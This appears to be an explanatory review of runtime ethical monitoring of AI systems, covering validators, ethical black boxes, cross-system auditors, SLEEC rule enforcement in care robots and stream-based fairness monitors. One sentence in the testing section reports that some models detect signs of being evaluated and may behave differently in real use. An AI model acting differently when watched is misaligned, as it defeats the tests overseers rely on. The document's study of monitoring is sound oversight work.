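# Monitoring the ethical behaviour of AI systems in operation: validators, recorders and cross-system auditors

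## The three monitoring components and where they come from

Runtime monitoring of an AI system means observing the system while people use it and reporting what it does. Many runtime monitors check for technical trouble, such as slow responses or falling accuracy. Ethical monitors check the system's conduct, such as whether it treats groups of people alike or lets a person overrule it. An ethical monitor needs an *ethical requirement*, a statement of how the system should behave that is precise enough for a program to check. It also needs somebody to report to, usually the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system in practice (EU law calls it the deployer), and sometimes the *provider*, which developed the system and put it on the market. An *oversight body*, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, may examine the system from outside.

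This monitoring relies mainly on three components. A *continuous validator* checks a system's outcomes against ethical requirements and raises an alert when the system breaches one. An *ethical black box* stores a system's sensor data, decisions and actions for later investigation. A *global-view auditor* collects records from several systems and identifies discrepancies between them. A group at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, presented all three together in work published in 2022.

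### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers catch many problems by testing AI systems before release, but these tests have limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most such tests take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. Researchers have also found models that detect signs of being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in actual use.

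*Continuous Validation for Data Analytics Systems* (Staples, Zhu and Grundy, 2016), written as a mock history looking back from 2025, makes an older argument about data analysis rather than chatbots. Testers can check conventional software against a specification, but for a machine-learning system the training data are often the only statement of what users need. Inspecting the model then seldom shows whether it meets those needs, so testers have to rely on representative cases, which may not stay representative. For example, a lender that begins advertising to younger customers changes the population its model scores. Engineers call such a change in the inputs *data drift*. The model also changes if it keeps learning from live data, and using the system can itself change what users need. Staples and colleagues add that testing models separately will not reveal whether they work together.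 Two models that are each adequate alone may fail in combination because each depends on hidden regularities in its own training data.

Some harms also show up only across many decisions. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 52 per cent from another. Each refusal may look defensible by itself. A week of decisions doesn't settle much either. With 50 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more nearly half the time, even if the lender treated both groups identically. With 2,000 from each group, chance would almost never do so. A pre-release test can look for such a gap in past applications, but the decisions that matter are made only once the system is in use.

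Unlike testing, monitoring usually finds a breach after somebody has suffered it. That is a reason to do both, and Rao and colleagues want the findings from use to inform the next round of tests. The practice is still immature. Their centre held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one of them said. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts, but ethics has no category of its own. A requirement that a lender treat groups alike might count as compliance where a law demands it and as something else where none does.

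### How Data61 collected the designs

In software engineering, a *pattern* is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. In *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) described fourteen patterns that engineers can build into an AI system as product features, including the validator, the black box and the auditor. (Liming Zhu also co-wrote the 2016 paper.) They saw a gap between ethical principles that were too general to build from and algorithms that covered only the few principles, such as fairness, that can be expressed mathematically.

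The group found its patterns through a systematic literature review, which uses fixed search terms and selection rules. It searched five academic databases and search engines for "AI", "responsible", "solution" and their synonyms. It kept papers that presented a concrete design or process and dropped those that discussed only high-level frameworks. For a fuller version, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the search to material from companies and governments, and ended with 205 academic items and 69 others. They counted each company once, so Microsoft's thirteen tools made a single item.

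A review of this kind establishes only that somebody has proposed a design. The inclusion rules did not require evidence that the design had prevented a harm or helped an investigator, and the entries list benefits and drawbacks without measuring them. Lu and colleagues ended the 2023 paper with a plan to validate the catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects. Until somebody does that, the catalogue is best read as a set of well-organised proposals.

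### What goes in and what comes out

The validator checks the system's outcomes against the ethical requirements. The usual example in Lu and colleagues is a navigation system, whose outcome is the route it suggests. Engineers decide in advance when and how often to run the check. The validator produces both feedback tied to a version of the system and a "rebuild alert", a signal that the system needs retraining or repair. Operators and data scientists use these reports.

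A validator monitors outcomes, whereas ordinary performance monitoring tracks outputs, using figures such as accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right. Monitoring outcomes means checking whether the system delivers the promised benefits and behaves appropriately in the situation. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), written six months before the pattern collection, explained this distinction and found that existing work dealt mainly with outputs.

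The validator's listed drawback is that it is poorly suited to ethical risks that are hard to quantify. This limitation matters because CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, the entry in the online catalogue, ties the component to all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, from fairness to contestability (the ability of people to challenge a decision). Engineers can choose from several numerical definitions of fairness, but they have little to compute for human-centred values, another of the eight. An operator who sees no alerts therefore learns something only about the requirements that somebody managed to turn into numbers.

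The products that CSIRO lists as known uses support this point. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor watches for *bias drift*, a change over time in a measure of how differently a model treats groups. Qualdo tracks data quality and model drift, and Azure Monitor is a general monitoring service. The fourth entry is a mix of OpenAI's practices, including its usage policies. According to AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the Amazon tool checks predictions for bias at regular intervals and can notify the customer when the measure passes a threshold, which makes it a real validator for one kind of requirement. A bank using it could learn that approval rates had diverged between groups, but not whether refused applicants had received honest reasons or whether anyone had read their appeals. Amazon closed the product to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to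 AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*.

Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023), in *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines*, also criticised the Data61 patterns for lacking critical components for monitoring a system from end to end. They proposed additions, including one they call "ethical drift detection". Their evidence was a survey of experts at eight organisations, including CSIRO, mostly about how those organisations already managed data, privacy and risk. The survey gives some idea of current practice but cannot show whether the new pattern detects ethical drift.

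The ethical black box takes its name and purpose from the flight recorder, an idea that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had applied to robots in 2017. According to CSIRO's *RAI Black Box*, it continuously records sensor data, the system's internal status, its decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and the effects, all with time and location. These records provide evidence for the people who set or enforce policy on responsible AI, including regulators, and for the system's users. Someone has to choose beforehand what to record and where to keep it, which is difficult because no one yet knows which data will be crucial after an accident. The listed drawback is that the recorder may compromise privacy by collecting sensitive data. The earlier roadmap instead named slower performance and extra development work. All three known uses are research projects or proposals, including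 an effort to build recorders for social robots.

"Black box" also has an unrelated meaning in this field: a model whose workings nobody can interpret. *Opaque model* is a safer name for such a model. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Lu and colleagues' roadmap cites a survey on explaining opaque models among its sources for the auditor.

The auditor compares data from several AI systems, or from several AI components inside one system. Its main example, which goes back to a framework from researchers at Fujitsu, is a collision between autonomous vehicles, each with its own perception of the road. According to CSIRO's *Global View Auditor*, an auditor that finds a discrepancy may alert the system whose perception was wrong, in time to avoid harm, or it may identify liability after the event. Its output has the same readers as the recorder's. The drawback is that collecting and reconciling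 conflicting data from many places takes longer.

The auditor can show that records conflict, but that alone doesn't "identify liability". If one car's record has the light red and the other's has it green, at least one record is wrong. Finding out which requires further evidence, and who must pay is a legal question. The auditor is also the least developed of the three components. Lu and colleagues rated its applicability "low" in the roadmap, against "high" for the validator and the recorder. The known uses that CSIRO lists are an audit platform for medical AI, a vendor's audit tools and an NVIDIA scheme for auditing deep-learning models. As CSIRO describes them, these examine models rather than reconcile conflicting records from separate systems.

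These components appear under several names, though their designs stayed much the same. The March 2022 roadmap has a "continuous validator" and a "cross-system auditor". By September 2022 these had become the "continuous ethical validator" and the "global-view auditor". The 2023 catalogue paper kept "ethical", but the online catalogue replaced it with "RAI", for responsible AI, which gives "continuous RAI validator" and "RAI black box".

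### Detecting, intervening, recording and comparing

Monitoring involves four separate tasks: detecting breaches, intervening, recording and comparing records. People often speak of it as one activity, and an operator who buys a component for one task may believe it covers the others. A validator detects breaches and raises an alert, but does not intervene. An *enforcer* is a monitor that also changes the system's behaviour to keep it within the requirements. A recorder preserves evidence but does not flag breaches. Only the auditor compares one record with another.

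The Data61 collection has no pattern called an enforcer. The closest is what Lu and colleagues call the AI mode switcher, a set of controls that includes a kill switch, a human override, a fallback to the system's previous state, and a built-in guard that keeps the AI component within predefined conditions of use. Only the guard works without a person operating it. The distinction between monitoring and enforcement is not always clear. An auditor that alerts a car to an error in its perception of the road is close to intervening, and an operator could connect a validator's alert directly to a kill switch, which would make the pair an enforcer. But making that connection is a separate decision with separate risks, because a mistaken alert takes a few minutes of someone's attention, whereas a mistaken shutdown can leave people without a service they depend on.

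### One loan system, three components

A hypothetical bank uses a model it bought to decide on personal loans. A second AI system, from another company, reads applicants' bank statements and passes on an income figure. The bank's own rule is that approval rates for applicants under 30 and for older applicants must stay within five percentage points of each other each quarter. In the pre-release test on past applications, the gap was two points. The bank then runs an advertising campaign aimed at self-employed people, many of them young.

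At the end of the quarter, the validator receives the 2,000 decisions for each age group and computes approval rates of 60 and 52 per cent. It sends the bank's data scientists an alert that names the model version. The alert includes no explanation and does not reverse any refusals.

An investigator at the bank now opens the recorder. For each application, it holds the data the model received, the model version, the score, what the loan officer did and the letter sent. Many of the refused younger applicants have a recorded income of zero. This is suspicious, but the investigator cannot tell from the loan system's own record whether the applicants had no income or the figure was lost before it reached the model.

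So the bank turns to the auditor, which compares the loan system's records with the income reader's. For the same applicants at the same times, the income reader recorded irregular earnings averaging £2,900 a month. It sent them as a list of monthly amounts, but the loan model was built to accept a single number and treated the list as zero. The comparison shows that the fault was in the hand-over between the two systems. Whether the bank, the model's provider or the income company should bear the loss depends on their contracts and the law.

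Lu and colleagues distinguish the loan officer, an "AI user", from the loan applicant, an "impacted subject" who may want to contest the decision. The catalogue's online entries for the three components list operators, data scientists, governors, users and consumers as the people affected. They leave out impacted subjects, even though the recorder holds the applicants' bank statements.

An enforcer could have spared many of them the refusal by holding back every refusal with a recorded income of zero and passing the case to a loan officer. This rule would have worked from the first day of the campaign if someone had thought of it. But an enforcer that checks one application at a time cannot enforce the five-point limit, because no single refusal breaches it.

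## Checking behaviour against written ethical rules

A program can check each case separately against the rule about recorded incomes of zero, but it needs statistics across many cases to check the limit on the gap in approval rates. Much of the research on written rules for single cases concerns robots that look after people, where one badly timed act can do harm.

### From a principle to a rule

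Many of these robots' rules are *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural). *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced them and a method for deriving them.

Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. Its designers first choose the relevant principles, including autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. A program cannot check autonomy directly, so the designers pick observable stand-ins, or *proxies*, in this case the user's consent and spoken instructions. They then match each proxy to the robot's abilities. This robot recognises speech and controls the curtains, so one preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

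Users, carers, lawyers and others then ask what harm the rule could do. Open curtains might expose somebody who is undressed, so they add an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains shut and explains why. But a refusal may badly upset the user, so they add a second exception that if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. They stop when another round of questions no longer seems to improve the rule.

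The finished rule gives up some privacy to protect the user's autonomy and state of mind. The method records the judgement of the people consulted that this is the right trade, but doesn't prove it, and other people may judge differently. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the robot also warns the distressed user.

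### Which exception wins

A SLEEC rule with two exceptions has this form:

IF C₀ THEN O₀, UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁, UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂.

Each C is a condition, usually something the robot can sense, and each O is a duty, or "obligation". To run the rule, a programmer has to know exactly what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked this out with sentences such as "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." If Ana is not in Rome, she attends. It is tempting to add that if she is in Rome, she does not, but the sentence leaves that open, since she might join remotely. "Unless" therefore settles only what happens when the exception does not hold, and "in which case" has to supply the rest. On this reading, the rule above becomes three statements:

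- If C₀ holds and C₁ does not, the duty is O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ hold and C₂ does not, the duty is O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ all hold, the duty is O₂.

In symbols, this is (C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂). A later exception overrides an earlier one, but it applies only if the earlier one also holds, because it is an exception to that exception.

The rule language in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) treats exceptions differently. The last exception whose condition holds takes precedence, whether or not the earlier conditions hold. Casadei and colleagues' description of their rules fits this reading, but their formula also requires every earlier condition to hold. The choice can affect whether a nurse is called under other rules, but it makes no difference to the curtain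 rule, because a user who is dressed and distressed gets open curtains either way.

### The exercise rule in three situations

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built SLEEC@run.time, software that holds a robot to such rules while it works. Their scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. Nine rules cover its conduct during exercise, at meals and when somebody asks for medical data. One of them applies during training sessions:

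- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how the patient wants to go on,
- unless the patient has physical problems from the exercises, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

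Suppose the plan calls for twelve repetitions and the patient has stopped.

| Situation | Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient did all twelve | No | No | No | Show the next exercise after a minute's rest |
| The patient did seven, and encouragement did not help | Yes | Yes | No | Ask on the screen whether to rest, stop or continue |
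| The patient did seven, encouragement did not help, and a knee hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announce the suspension and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues label each part of the rule with the principles behind it. Showing the next exercise does the patient good, asking on the screen respects autonomy and dignity, and alerting the nurse limits harm. These labels help the people who write and review the rules, but the robot's program uses only the conditions and duties.

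Suppose the patient completes all twelve repetitions and hurts a knee on the last one. SLEEC@run.time uses the chained reading from Troquard and colleagues. Because the patient did not do too few repetitions, the program does not check for physical problems, and the duty is to show the next exercise after a minute. On the other reading, the program would alert the nurse. The mealtime rule has the same structure. It requires calling a nurse because of a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient at risk who is awake gets a reminder to eat.

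De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately ordered the exercise rule so that the robot would try encouragement first and not suspend a session over a passing lack of motivation. They add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic programming, outside the SLEEC rules. That would cover a collapse, but not a lesser problem such as a sore knee. A nurse who read the rule in plain English would probably expect pain to stop the session, however many repetitions the patient had done.

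### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

SLEEC@run.time is an enforcer because it changes what the robot does. It is a separate layer of software around the robot that runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. One example is the patient who stopped after seven repetitions and did not respond to encouragement.

In the monitoring step, the software collects data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. A count of seven repetitions against a target of twelve becomes "fewer repetitions than expected: true". This conversion involves some ethical choices that a person reading only the rules would not see. For instance, one rule mentions a room that is "too warm", and the code defines that as 26 degrees Celsius or more.

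A change in any condition starts the analysis. A rule engine, the program that holds the rules in executable form, tests the conditions in order and finds the part of the rule that applies. The same run also does the planning by producing the duty to ask the patient on the screen and any delay or deadline. In the execution step, the software translates the duty into tasks and passes them to the robot's own task manager, which puts them ahead of its planned tasks.

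The rules are separate from the robot's other programming, so the operator can upload a corrected set while the robot is running. An operator could turn the system into a validator by keeping the monitoring and analysis, comparing the duty with what the robot did, and raising an alert when the two differed.

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can miss unacceptable behaviour if the rules leave out a principle or one of the robot's functions. The behaviour may then not meet the condition of any rule, in which case the loop's corrective steps do not start.

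### What the 750 tests measured

To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases. Each gave random values to the conditions in the nine rules and listed the duties that should follow. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and a workstation on the same wireless network ran the enforcement software. The computed duty matched the expected one in every case, so the true failure rate for cases drawn in the same way is very likely below 0.4 per cent.

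The robot received the duty an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. The rule engine accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. Passing messages and preparing the engine's input took most of the rest. The delay hardly matters for a robot that is about to wait a minute. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about two metres in 76 milliseconds, so a carmaker would have to examine the delay more closely.

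The rule engine is fast enough for rule sets of the size that people now write, although larger sets take longer. The team ran 5,500 further tests on 110 artificial sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default duty and each exception as a clause. The engine's time grew roughly as the number of clauses to the power 2.07, so doubling the clauses made it take about four times as long. Sets of around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds. The care robot's nine rules have only about 23 clauses. The largest published set that the team used for comparison, written for a car, has about 58, and the engine took some 15 milliseconds on an artificial set of similar size.

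The perfect score does not measure perception, because the test program supplied the conditions directly. The robot never had to count repetitions on camera or recognise that somebody was in pain. Perception is likely to be a large source of error in practice. If a robot judged each of the exercise rule's four conditions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right only 81 per cent of the time. Some of these mistakes, though not all, would change the duty.

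The tests also checked only whether the software applied the rules faithfully, not whether the rules were good. A case counted as correct when the duty matched what the chained reading of the rules required. The robot could therefore go on to the next exercise after a patient had finished the repetitions and hurt a knee, and the case would still count as correct.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the right duties. This was a demonstration rather than a trial with patients, and the prototype did not yet handle delays and deadlines, such as the one-minute rest.

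The evidence for the quality of the rules comes from interviews with four experts. All four were academics in computer science and related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, and the team chose them partly because they were easy to reach. One comment led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired, and another to a better way of handling a room that is too warm when the patient wants the door closed. Two experts thought that withholding a patient's data without consent served the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as simply a legal requirement, and the team agreed with the third. No nurse or patient took part, although Townsend and colleagues wanted users and carers to help write the rules.

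### Finding faulty rules before use

Software can detect some bad rules before a robot is used with patients. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor, but must not call if the person does not assent. The exception is meant to protect autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would leave that person without help.

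A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC can expose this fault by translating the rules into logic. It searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys the rules and calls for help for an unresponsive person, and finds none. In the revised rule, the exception applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability to ask something like "Are you okay?" and detect whether the person answers.

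Another check finds rules that conflict. The same robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but another rule forbids the call for several minutes after a fallen user declines help. If the alarm goes off just after the user declines, the robot cannot follow both rules. Cutting the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the robot then always has time to call within the two minutes.

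Engineers can also check a robot's design against its rules, using methods from *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the designers let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checking tool returns a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help only after five minutes.

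Checking whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules can be slow. Troquard and colleagues proved that the problem is, in general, *coNP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. The check is easier for a running robot because the monitoring step has already determined whether each condition holds.

LEGOS-SLEEC can compare the rules with the robot's purpose and a list of outcomes to avoid, but people have to write both down. It could find the fault in the exercise rule if somebody listed "starting a new exercise while the patient is in pain" as an outcome to avoid.

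### Two earlier designs

Enforcers of this kind are older than SLEEC rules. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan designed one for autonomous weapons in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains how it worked. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, put the evidence about the situation into logical form and compared it with prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed the command if it found any violation. Otherwise, it searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. Arkin and colleagues specified that when the governor intervened, it should notify both the human operator and the planning system, so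 that the planning system could find another plan.

The design assumed that the weapon could tell legitimate targets from other people and objects with known accuracy, and the case studies supplied that information in advance. The tests of SLEEC@run.time had the same gap, but far more is at stake with a weapon.

Alan Winfield, who later co-proposed the ethical black box, took another approach with colleagues in Bristol. Their *consequence engine* simulates each action open to a robot and compares the predicted results. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe a robot that detects a person walking towards a hole. The engine can score each person's predicted outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise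 it picks the action with the best outcome for the person. Here it steps into the person's path, because a collision has a lower score than a fall.

The Bristol group tried this with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. Their code used a weighted sum of distances and dangers instead of the simple scores. With one "person" in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Its success depended on sensor noise, which "person" moved first and whether there was time to reach both.

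Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid and proved that a person never fell if the robot had registered the danger and had a clear path. They could not prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof therefore covers only the robot's choice, given what it has detected and can reach.

A consequence engine can act before anyone is hurt if its predictions are good. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation works much better for collisions than for threats to autonomy or to privacy within a family. A SLEEC rule needs no prediction because it uses a proxy such as consent, but it covers only conditions that its writers anticipated.

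Both older designs judge single actions or short plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by keeping a running total of a system's deviations from acceptable behaviour. SLEEC rules can have the same weakness. Under the rule added as a result of the interviews, the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. If the patient complains ten times, the robot can encourage them ten times and comply with the rule each time.

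### Can anyone write dignity down as conditions?

Some people object to checking behaviour against written ethical rules because they think dignity and respect cannot be reduced to a list of conditions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) explains part of the difficulty. The meaning of a general ethical term depends on the context, but engineers can implement only a reduced version tied to one interpretation. In choosing that interpretation, they may settle a long-standing philosophical dispute only because they need an answer to build the software. Alan Turing made a related point in 1950 when he argued that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

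Townsend and colleagues' examples show how much of an ethical principle can be lost when it is turned into specific actions. To respect the dignity of people in care, they suggest using a person's preferred title, keeping sensitive information confidential, letting people make their own tea if they want to, leaving doors open so that they can move about, and helping with religious dress. A robot could do all of this and still fail to respect an adult's dignity by speaking to her as if she were a toddler.

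Townsend and colleagues accept much of the objection, and they quote Turing themselves. They claim only that a set of rules can give practical form to some of a principle's key features. They also accept that no list of exceptions can be complete, and they propose to elicit exceptions from the people concerned and revise the rules when new problems appear. Their modest claim is that a robot with carefully chosen rules will treat people better than a robot without them. This is plausible for a robot with a few well-understood tasks. For example, a hospital's rule that staff must knock before entering covers only part of what respect means, but patients are still better off with it.

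The rules also lose differences of degree. The care robot counts a room as "too warm" at 26 degrees but not at 25.9. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This would remove the sudden jump between the two temperatures, though somebody would still have to decide how warm a room must be before the robot acts. Other monitors leave the policy in ordinary language and use a language model to interpret it, but they lose the predictability of fixed conditions.

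A harder problem for the reply is that revision depends on somebody noticing that a rule is wrong. An enforcer that measures only obedience to the rules cannot detect this. When the robot shows another exercise to the patient with the sore knee, the enforcer records the duty as fulfilled. The patient, a nurse or somebody who later goes through the records has to raise the complaint. People may also disagree about how to correct the rule. Townsend and colleagues expect that some disagreements will never be resolved, and Calinescu and colleagues consider that a failure to agree on the requirements can be a good reason not to deploy the system at all.

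## Detecting unfair treatment in a stream of decisions

Unlike a SLEEC rule, the bank's limit on the gap in approval rates applies to many decisions together. When the bank refuses a 26-year-old with irregular earnings, nobody can observe what it would have decided about the same person at 45, so a monitor has to count decisions and compare groups. The monitor also has to know each person's group, which is often sensitive information.

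### Two numerical definitions

*Demographic parity* requires that groups receive a favourable decision at nearly the same rate. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, write it as

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε.

A = 1 means a favourable decision, G is the person's group, and ε is the largest gap allowed, which is 0.05 for the bank. P(A = 1 | G = 1) is the probability that somebody in group 1 receives the favourable decision.

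This definition takes account of chance but of no other reason for a difference. Suppose one university department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another admits 20 per cent, and both treat men and women identically. If 80 of 100 women apply to the stricter department and 80 of 100 men apply to the other, the university admits 28 women and 52 men. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Conditional statistical parity* deals with it by comparing only people who share some legitimate factor, such as the department they applied to. Somebody has to decide in advance which factors are legitimate. If the university had steered women towards the stricter department, comparing within departments would hide the unfairness.

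Some systems make predictions that later turn out right or wrong, and for these there is a definition that takes account of the truth. *Equalized odds* requires two gaps to be small:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 0)| ≤ ε

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 1)| ≤ ε

Ŷ is the prediction and Y is what happened. The upper line compares *false positive rates*, the share of people predicted to do something among those who did not do it. The lower line compares *true positive rates*, the share predicted to do it among those who did. A weaker requirement, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the lower line. In lending, it compares approval rates among people who would repay.

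The best-known dispute over these rates concerns COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges in the United States have used it when setting bail and sentences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its predictions in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants.

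### Estimating a rate from few cases

A monitor doesn't know the probabilities in these formulas, so it replaces them with estimates from the cases seen so far. Early estimates swing wildly. If an employer rejects the first woman who applies and accepts the first man, the observed gap is 100 percentage points. To prevent a burst of false alarms at the start, Baumeister and colleagues use a smoothed estimate:

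estimate = (S_AB + prior × k) / (S_B + k)

S_B is the number of people who meet the condition, for example women who have applied. S_AB is the number of those who also had the outcome, for example women who were accepted. The prior is the rate the monitor's designers expect before they see any data, and k is the weight they give to that expectation. This is the same as adding k imaginary applicants to each group and accepting them at the prior rate.

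With a prior of 0.5, k = 24 and a threshold of 0.1, the same acceptance rates can produce different verdicts:

| Applicants per group | Women accepted | Men accepted | Estimate for women | Estimate for men | Gap | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 14/34 = 0.412 | 17/34 = 0.5 | 0.088 | No |
| 40 | 8 | 20 | 20/64 = 0.3125 | 32/64 = 0.5 | 0.1875 | Yes |

The employer accepts 20 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men in both rows. When both groups have n applicants, smoothing multiplies the observed gap by n/(n + k), so it favours a finding of fairness when there are few applicants and has less effect as their number grows. An observed gap of 30 points triggers an alert once each group has more than 12 applicants, whereas a gap of 12 points needs more than 120.

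Smoothing doesn't remove false alarms. If an employer gives men and women the same 50 per cent chance and 40 of each apply, luck alone would push the smoothed gap over the threshold about 15 per cent of the time. Raising k or the threshold would make false alarms rarer, but more women would have to apply to a biased employer before the bias triggered an alarm.

### The hiring and seminar simulations

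Baumeister and colleagues wrote their monitors in RTLola, a language for describing checks on streams of data. An engineer writes equations that turn incoming events into running totals, and adds a *trigger*, a condition that produces an alert. To check fairness, the monitor first collects all events about the same person, since an application and its result may arrive separately. It then updates the counts for that person's group, computes the smoothed rates and compares the highest group rate with the lowest. This works for any number of groups. The RTLola monitor was faster than both a simple version built on SQLite, an ordinary database, and a more advanced one built on RisingWave, a database designed for streams. The SQLite version took more than 100 seconds to check conditional statistical parity for 500 applicants.

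The team tested the monitor on a simulated company, using the prior, weight and threshold in the table above. In the unfair version, men had a 50 per cent chance of getting the job and women had a 20 per cent chance. The monitor raised alerts continuously from about time point 85. In the fair version, both had a 50 per cent chance and the monitor raised no alerts. The monitor did well at detecting a very large gap, but the absence of false alerts was partly luck, because chance alone can often trigger an alert at this threshold. A 12-point gap would have been much harder to detect.

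In a larger simulation, the number of alerts depended strongly on the settings. The team simulated a university allocating seminar places to 100 applicants at a time, with 2,000 rounds for each of four methods. The university accepted applicants by order of arrival, by lottery, by qualifications, or by a method that aimed at equal acceptance rates for men and women over time. With k = 54 and a threshold of 0.085, the equal-rates method still set off 1,031 alerts. Lower settings generally produced more alerts. With the threshold at 0.1, the lottery set off about 6 times as many alerts as the equal-rates method when k was 30, and 187 times as many when k was 80.

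Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing settings that give the desired contrast between methods. But a lottery gives every applicant for a seminar the same chance, so whether alerts about it are false alarms depends on the fairness requirement. Most are false if the requirement concerns each applicant's chance of a place, but they are correct if it concerns who actually got one, because the acceptance rates did differ.

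Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate this distinction with coin tosses. An observer can compute the share of heads so far exactly, but has to infer the coin's bias. The bank's rule is about actual approval rates in a quarter, so rates of 60 and 52 per cent breach it, and the bank can establish this without statistical inference. It does need inference to find out whether its model has a lasting tendency to favour older applicants, which it needs to know before it pays for retraining.

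### Reporting a range instead of a verdict

The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) output a range after every observation, with a stated confidence that the true value lies inside it. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single estimate with a threshold does not. It narrows as decisions accumulate.

For a rate that stays constant, Cano and colleagues give a simple formula for the margin on either side of the estimate. After t decisions, with an allowed error probability of δ, it is

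margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t).

The bank has 2,000 decisions in each age group. To be 95 per cent confident about both rates at once, it can allow an error probability of 2.5 per cent for each, which gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points. The older group's underlying approval rate is then between 56.7 and 63.3 per cent and the younger group's is between 48.7 and 55.3, so the gap is between 1.4 and 14.6 points. The bank can be confident that the model favours older applicants, but not that the underlying gap exceeds five points. These margins are cautious because they hold whatever the true rates are. The usual textbook approximation gives a range of about 4.9 to 11.1 points, which only just includes five.

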